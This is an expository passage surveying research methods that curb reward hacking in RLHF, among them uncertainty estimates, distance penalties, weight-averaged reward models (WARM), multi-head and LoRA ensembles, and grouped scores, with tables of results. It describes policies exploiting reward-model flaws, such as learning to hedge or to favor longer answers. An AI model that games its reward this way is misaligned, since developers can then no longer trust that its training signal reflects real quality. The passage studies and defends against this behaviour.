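Another measure of uncertainty might catch the shared errors that disagreement between separately trained models misses. *RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compared four methods: an ensemble of small scoring networks on top of one frozen language model, an ensemble of lightweight add-ons to a language model's layers, repeated scoring with random parts of one network switched off, and a single linear scoring layer with a statistical estimate of the uncertainty in its weights. Each method gave every answer a range of plausible scores. A prediction about a pair of answers counted as confident if the two answers' ranges did not overlap. The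 researchers rewarded confident correct predictions and penalized confident wrong ones.

The linear layer did best in most settings, but the small scoring networks did better on one of the three training sets. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that kept the language model frozen did much better when it had already been tuned as a reward model on about 26 million comparisons than when it was general-purpose. Most earlier work had started from general-purpose models, so its uncertainty estimates were probably worse than they needed to be.

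The comparison used RewardBench, a standard collection of answer pairs, and deliberately left out reinforcement learning to study the estimates on their own. It therefore does not show whether any of the four methods would recognize the answers an optimized policy produces, which are the answers ensembles fail on.

### Penalizing distance instead of disagreement

Another approach is to measure how unusual an answer is, regardless of the scores the reward models give it. The familiarity penalty of Yu and colleagues does this. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proposes another such method, which needs only one reward model.

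This reward model first compresses each answer into a short list of numbers, s, and computes the score from s alone. Training rewards correct predictions of human preferences and penalizes the amount of information that s carries about the answer. Features that don't help to predict preferences therefore tend to drop out. The researchers then run the starting policy's answers through the same network and record the average μ and the covariance matrix Σ of their compressed forms. During reinforcement learning, the policy receives

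R = r − γ·D, where D = √[(s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)].

D is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an answer is from the average relative to how much ordinary answers vary in that direction. An answer two units from the average has a distance of 1 if the standard deviation in that direction is 2, and a distance of 4 if it is 0.5. The weight γ sets the strength of the penalty. With γ = 0.5, an answer that scores 5 at a distance of 10 gets a final reward of 0, while an answer that scores 2 at a distance of 2 gets 1, so the more unusual answer loses even if every reward model would have overrated it.

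Miao and colleagues tested four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They asked GPT-4 to flag answers that were needlessly cautious, off-target, wordy or repetitive, and these answers lay much further from the average than normal ones did. GPT-4 also compared the final policies. The table gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses for the full method on Llama 2, on prompts that test helpfulness and prompts that test harmlessness:

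| Opponent | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, mean | 50.9 / 35.5 / 13.6 | 57.2 / 32.3 / 10.5 |
| Ensemble, WCO | 45.5 / 37.8 / 16.7 | 51.3 / 33.8 / 14.9 |
| Ensemble, UWO | 50.3 / 33.8 / 15.9 | 56.5 / 32.7 / 10.8 |
| Same reward model, KL penalty | 57.0 / 30.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 45.8 / 24.2 |
| Same reward model, no penalty | 28.2 / 47.6 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 44.5 / 16.3 |

The method clearly beat all three kinds of ensemble, but the last row indicates that on helpfulness most of the advantage came from the compression. When the distance penalty was added, wins exceeded losses by only four points. The penalty helped more on harmlessness, where the policy still did some reward hacking when trained with the compressed reward model alone. The comparison may also understate how well ensembles can perform. The KL penalty appears only as a separate method, so the ensembles seem to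 have run without the small KL penalty that Coste and colleagues found they needed.

The distance penalty did much better than a KL penalty on helpfulness and slightly better on harmlessness. A KL penalty applies to any change in the policy's word probabilities, including harmless changes of phrasing, whereas the distance penalty applies only to changes that remain after the compression. Both penalties can also hold back real improvements.

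Developers also can't simply add the penalty to a reward model they already have. Miao and colleagues found that outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal features did not reliably correspond to hacked answers.

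## Averaging the weights, and other ways to keep the cost of one model

An ensemble of M reward models needs M times the memory and computation of a single model to score an answer, and PPO needs new scores throughout training. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) found that one reward model with 1.1 billion parameters scored a batch of 32 answers in 0.38 seconds, while an ensemble of four took 1.54 seconds. A developer who runs several reward models may also have to make each one smaller, and smaller reward models resist overoptimization less well. Several methods therefore try to get the benefits of an ensemble from a single network.

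### How weight averaging works

Ramé and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, merge the reward models before using them. Their method, WARM (weight averaged reward models), has three steps:

1. Start M reward models from the same pretrained language model and give them all the same initial scoring layer.
2. Train each one on the same preference data, with small variations between the runs.
3. Average the M values of each weight to get a single network: φ = (φ₁ + … + φ_M)/M.

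The runs differed in the order of the examples, the learning rate, and the dropout rate (the share of the network's units switched off at random during training). They also started from slightly different versions of the language model, saved after 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 steps of its earlier fine-tuning on good summaries. Training still takes M runs, but scoring takes no more computation than with one model.

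Averaging the weights of two neural networks usually produces a network that doesn't work. For example, a network with two hidden units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), can output x by subtracting the second from the first. A second network with the same units in the opposite order can also output x. But each unit's input weight is 1 in one network and −1 in the other, so the weights average to 0 and the merged network always outputs 0.

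Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights usually stay close enough to avoid this. They have a property called linear mode connectivity, which means that accuracy holds up along the straight line between their weights. For every λ between 0 and 1,

Acc((1 − λ)φ₁ + λφ₂) ≥ (1 − λ)·Acc(φ₁) + λ·Acc(φ₂).

If one model is 75% accurate and the other 77%, averaging their weights gives a model that is at least 76% accurate. This pattern has been observed but not proven in general, and it fails for networks trained from scratch, even if they start from identical random weights. WARM therefore needs shared pretraining, which rules out the pretrain ensembles that Eisenstein and colleagues found most robust.

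When the models' weights are close together, averaging the weights gives almost the same result as averaging the scores. If φ is the average of the weights and model i has weights φ + δᵢ, then to a first approximation its score for an answer is r(φ) + ∇r·δᵢ, where ∇r is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights. The δᵢ sum to zero, so the mean of these scores is r(φ), the merged network's score. Ramé and colleagues compared the two methods on 92,000 pairs of summaries that differed from the training data. With two models, both methods reached nearly the same accuracy and beat the single models by less than a percentage point.

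### Why averaging reduces memorization

The two methods differ more when some labels are wrong. Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels and found that the merged network reproduced the swapped labels less often than the ensemble. The merged network was also slightly less accurate on the correctly labeled training pairs, but slightly more accurate on new summaries. In the paper's main example, all the accuracies on new summaries were within about one percentage point of each other.

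To explain the difference, they analyze a simplified network in which the first layer detects features and the second layer weighs them. Each training run either learns a feature fully, in both layers, or misses it. Suppose that 2 runs out of 10 learn a quirk that helps to fit the wrong labels. In an ensemble, two models have a response of 1 to the quirk and eight have a response of 0, so the mean is 0.2. In the merged network, the first layer detects the quirk with a strength of 0.2, and the second layer multiplies this by its average weight of 0.2, which gives 0.04. In general, a feature that a run learns with probability p has weight p in a large ensemble and p² after averaging, or p^L if the network has L layers.

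| Feature | p | Weight in an ensemble | Weight after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real sign of quality | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Memorized quirk | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Length | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Averaging raises the ratio of the real sign to the quirk from 4.5 to about 20. Real networks don't learn features in this all-or-nothing way, so the calculation explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

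The calculation also shows a limit of averaging, which favors features that training finds reliably, whether or not they have anything to do with quality. If only a fifth of the runs learn to spot a subtle factual error, averaging suppresses that skill as strongly as the quirk. A shortcut that every run learns, such as preferring longer answers, keeps its full weight. In the table, the weight on length rises from 1.11 to 1.23 times the weight on the real sign of quality. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every model relies mainly on length, the merged one probably will too.

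### Results on summarization

Ramé and colleagues tested WARM on summaries of Reddit posts. PaLM-L, a large Google language model, labeled the preference data in place of people, and the reward models were much smaller models from the same family. In best-of-n with up to 1,000 samples, PaLM-L preferred the summary chosen by an averaged model to a random one up to 92.5% of the time. Summaries chosen by six averaged models won more often than they lost against those chosen by single models or by an ensemble of two.

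The advantage was larger in reinforcement learning. Summary quality, as scored by a separate, larger reward model, rose and then collapsed during training. Averaging more reward models delayed the collapse. One policy was trained for 3,500 steps with six averaged reward models, and another for 3,000 steps with the best single reward model. PaLM-L rated the first policy's summaries better 79.4% of the time.

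Averaging ten models delayed the collapse further but did not raise the peak. The researchers had added models to the average in order of accuracy, starting with the most accurate, so they suspect the last four were too weak to help. The averaged model also worked best with a weaker KL penalty than the single model needed.

These results don't establish that averaging beats an ensemble of the same size. Ramé and colleagues tested ensembles of only two models, citing the resources larger ones would need, so they never compared six averaged models with an ensemble of six. Another weakness is that the judge, PaLM-L, had also labeled the training data, so any bias in its ratings would have counted as quality. It rated the six-model policy's summaries above the starting policy's 99.8% of the time, which may partly reflect how well the policy had learned to produce what PaLM-L rates highly.

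A merged network also gives only one score per answer, so developers can't use disagreement between the models to lower the reward. Ramé and colleagues play down this loss because Eisenstein and colleagues had found that averaging the scores often worked about as well as more complex rules. But in Coste and colleagues' PPO experiments, penalizing the variance worked clearly better than averaging alone.

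Google has used weight averaging in released models. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), reinforcement learning for Gemma 3, a family of open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, drew on an improved version of WARM. Averaged reward models trained on human feedback supplied part of the reward, which also included feedback from running code and from checking mathematics answers against known solutions. Gemma 3 is evidence that weight averaging is practical at this scale. The report's account of this stage doesn't give the number of models averaged, and it doesn't show how much averaging helps because it doesn't compare training with and without it.

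Google's later translation models combined the outputs of several reward models. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) lists a general reward model adapted from the Gemma 3 setup alongside others, including one trained on human ratings of translation errors.

### Several scorers on one network

An ensemble can also save memory by having its members share most of their weights. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024), one language model feeds several scoring layers, called heads, and the lowest score becomes the reward. Each head adds only a few thousand weights, and one pass through the network produces all the scores.

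They compared a reward model with three heads to an ensemble of three full reward models. The policy and each reward model had 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 6.7 billion. In PPO, both methods reached similar gold rewards and avoided most of the decline that occurred with a single reward model. The three-head version also needed only one pass through the training data, whereas they trained the full models for three.

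This worked surprisingly well, given that the heads all use the same internal features. If the shared network doesn't distinguish a good answer from a bad one, none of the heads can. Gleave and Irving had found that even disagreement between separately fine-tuned models was only weakly related to error. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the results differ because their tasks included more open-ended questions than the earlier work on summaries. They tested one family of models with a gold model from the same family, so the result may not carry over to human judgments.

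Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets the members differ inside the network as well. It freezes each large weight matrix W and learns a small correction, so the layer uses W + BA, where A and B are thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers, while an A with eight rows and a B with eight columns together contain about 66,000. An ensemble can store W once and keep a separate correction, called an adapter, for each member. This saves much less computation than memory, because each adapter changes the signals passing through the network, so every member normally needs its own pass.

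*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) describes both designs. Its LoRA version trains the shared network on part of the preference data before adding the adapters. According to Fu and Xue, the paper found LoRA ensembles more effective against reward hacking than ensembles whose members differ only in their heads.

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that ordinary LoRA members were too alike. Their disagreement rose quickly at the start of reinforcement learning, which made it hard to distinguish good answers from those of an overoptimized policy later on. The researchers therefore added a training term that pushes the adapters apart. It stacks the A matrices of all the members and favors a high value of

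(sum of the singular values) / √(sum of their squares).

Singular values measure how far a matrix stretches space in different directions. Suppose the ensemble has two members and each A is a single row of length 1. If the rows are identical, the singular values are √2 and 0, and the ratio is 1. If the rows are perpendicular, both singular values are 1 and the ratio is 1.41. The term therefore favors adapters that respond to different features, although different features can still lead to the same mistake.

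Five such adapters on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters predicted 72.0% of human preferences correctly. Five ordinary adapters reached 71.0%, and a fully fine-tuned single model reached 68.5%. The method trained 1.25% as many parameters as full fine-tuning. The extra term made no difference to the accuracy of a smaller reward model that judged summaries of Reddit posts.

Diversity alone did not prevent overoptimization. When Zhai and colleagues optimized the ensemble's mean score on the summarization task, the gold reward still fell. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean removed the decline.

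### Merging experts after one training run

Fu and Xue's UMM-RM replaces WARM's separate training runs with a single run. It makes eight copies, called experts, of some of the network's internal layers. One shared expert processes every token (a word or piece of a word), and a small router picks two, four or six of the other seven for each token. After training on human preferences, the method averages the eight experts back into one layer, giving the shared expert 75% of the weight and dividing the rest according to a short calibration on 1,000 comparisons. All eight experts start from identical weights, which should help keep them close enough for averaging to work.

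The merged model scored answers as fast as an ordinary one and took about two hours to train, compared with one hour for a single model and four for an ensemble of four. Fu and Xue then used PPO to train policies of 1.1 billion parameters and had GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, compare their answers. With six experts picked per token, the results in percentages were:

| Opponent's reward model | Wins | Ties | Losses |
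|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 36.4 | 42.3 | 21.3 |
| Ensemble, mean | 22.0 | 60.4 | 17.6 |
| Ensemble, WCO | 28.3 | 60.2 | 11.5 |
| Ensemble, UWO | 23.9 | 62.4 | 13.7 |

UMM-RM's lead over the mean was small, and with four experts per token it lost to the mean more often than it won. It also reached higher gold rewards than WARM, but that version of WARM averaged only three models, which differed in their learning rates. With UMM-RM, gold reward still declined after its peak but ended well above the level reached with a single model.

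The reward models in these experiments were weak. On one test of helpfulness, the ordinary model agreed with human choices only 44.6% of the time, worse than guessing, and the six-expert UMM-RM reached 57.6%. Such a weak model may be much easier to improve on than a good one. The outcome also depended on the shared expert's weight. When Fu and Xue lowered it from 75% to 10%, the proxy reward kept rising late in training while the gold reward fell.

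### Grouping near-equal scores

A reward model can also mislead a policy by giving different scores to equally good answers. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this oversensitivity in *Discretizing Reward Models*. They asked for the name of a 2019 Wimbledon winner and scored possible answers with Skywork V1, a widely used reward model. Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, received −1.3. Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, received −19.3, slightly below the −18.8 for Jack Sock, who won nothing that year. Reinforcement learning trains the policy on these gaps, so the policy learns whatever style or content the reward model happens to favor among correct answers.

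Their remedy scores each answer four times with the same network, switching off a random 2% of its units each time. The spread of the four scores gives a standard deviation σ for each answer. If the errors are normal and independent, the probability that two answers' true scores differ by less than a chosen margin Δ is

P = Φ((Δ − d)/s) − Φ((−Δ − d)/s), where s = √(σ₁² + σ₂²).

Here d is the difference between the two scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The method puts answers in the same group only if P exceeds a threshold for every pair in the group. It then ranks the groups and uses the rank as the reward.

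For Skywork V1 the researchers chose Δ = 10 and a threshold of 0.8. If every σ is 2, P is 0.86 for Djokovic and Hsieh Su-wei, a women's doubles champion who scored −8.2, so they can share a group. P is 0.07 for Djokovic and Juan Sebastián Cabal, Farah's partner, who scored −15.4, so they can't. Grouping therefore removes small, meaningless differences but keeps large ones.

On a benchmark of questions with several correct answers, grouping raised the share of equally good pairs that Skywork V1 treated as ties from 42.4% to 52.5%. The share of good answers that it ranked clearly above bad ones fell from 99.2% to 97.4%. For another reward model, GRM, the share of pairs treated as ties rose from 41.4% to 78.5%, but the share of good answers ranked clearly above bad ones fell from 97.0% to 82.6%. Simply averaging the four scores brought no improvement, so the benefit came from the grouping.

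Viswanathan and colleagues also planted a flaw for the policy to exploit. In 20% of the training comparisons, the preferred answer was the one with hedging words such as "possibly". A policy trained on the raw scores hedged more and more and got worse at following instructions. Grouping the scores limited the hedging and preserved most of the policy's ability to follow instructions.

They then trained policies with four existing reward models and two strengths of KL penalty, and tested them on three benchmarks. Grouping did better in 10 of the 24 comparisons and significantly worse in none. But each result averaged only three runs, and in one comparison mathematics accuracy fell from 51.6% to 33.4% with grouping. That drop did not count as significant because one run had broken down, which made the spread between runs very wide. Some runs that used the raw scores broke down in the same way.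 Grouping lengthened training by about 15%. All the experiments used the same base model and reinforcement learning algorithm.

### Shortcuts that every model learns

None of these methods is designed to remove a preference for length that all the training runs pick up. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) proposes removing it by changing how a single reward model computes its score. This reward model describes each answer with a list of non-negative factors and multiplies each factor by a weight that is the same for all answers. Training pushes most factors and weights toward zero, which should leave only features consistently linked to human preferences.

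They tested the model on pairs in which the worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between score and length was 0.488 for an ordinary reward model and 0.123 for theirs. Trained on 40,000 comparisons, their model also predicted 74.2% of held-out preferences correctly, compared with 69.9% for an ensemble.

However, nothing in the method identifies length as a shortcut, so if longer answers win consistently in the training data, it can also keep a factor that tracks length. Duan and colleagues asked two experts to compare 50 pairs of answers, each with one answer from a policy trained with their reward model and one from the original Llama model. The experts preferred the trained policy 51% of the time and the original 31% of the time. That shows an improvement over the original model, but doesn't show whether an ensemble or an averaged model would have done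 as well.
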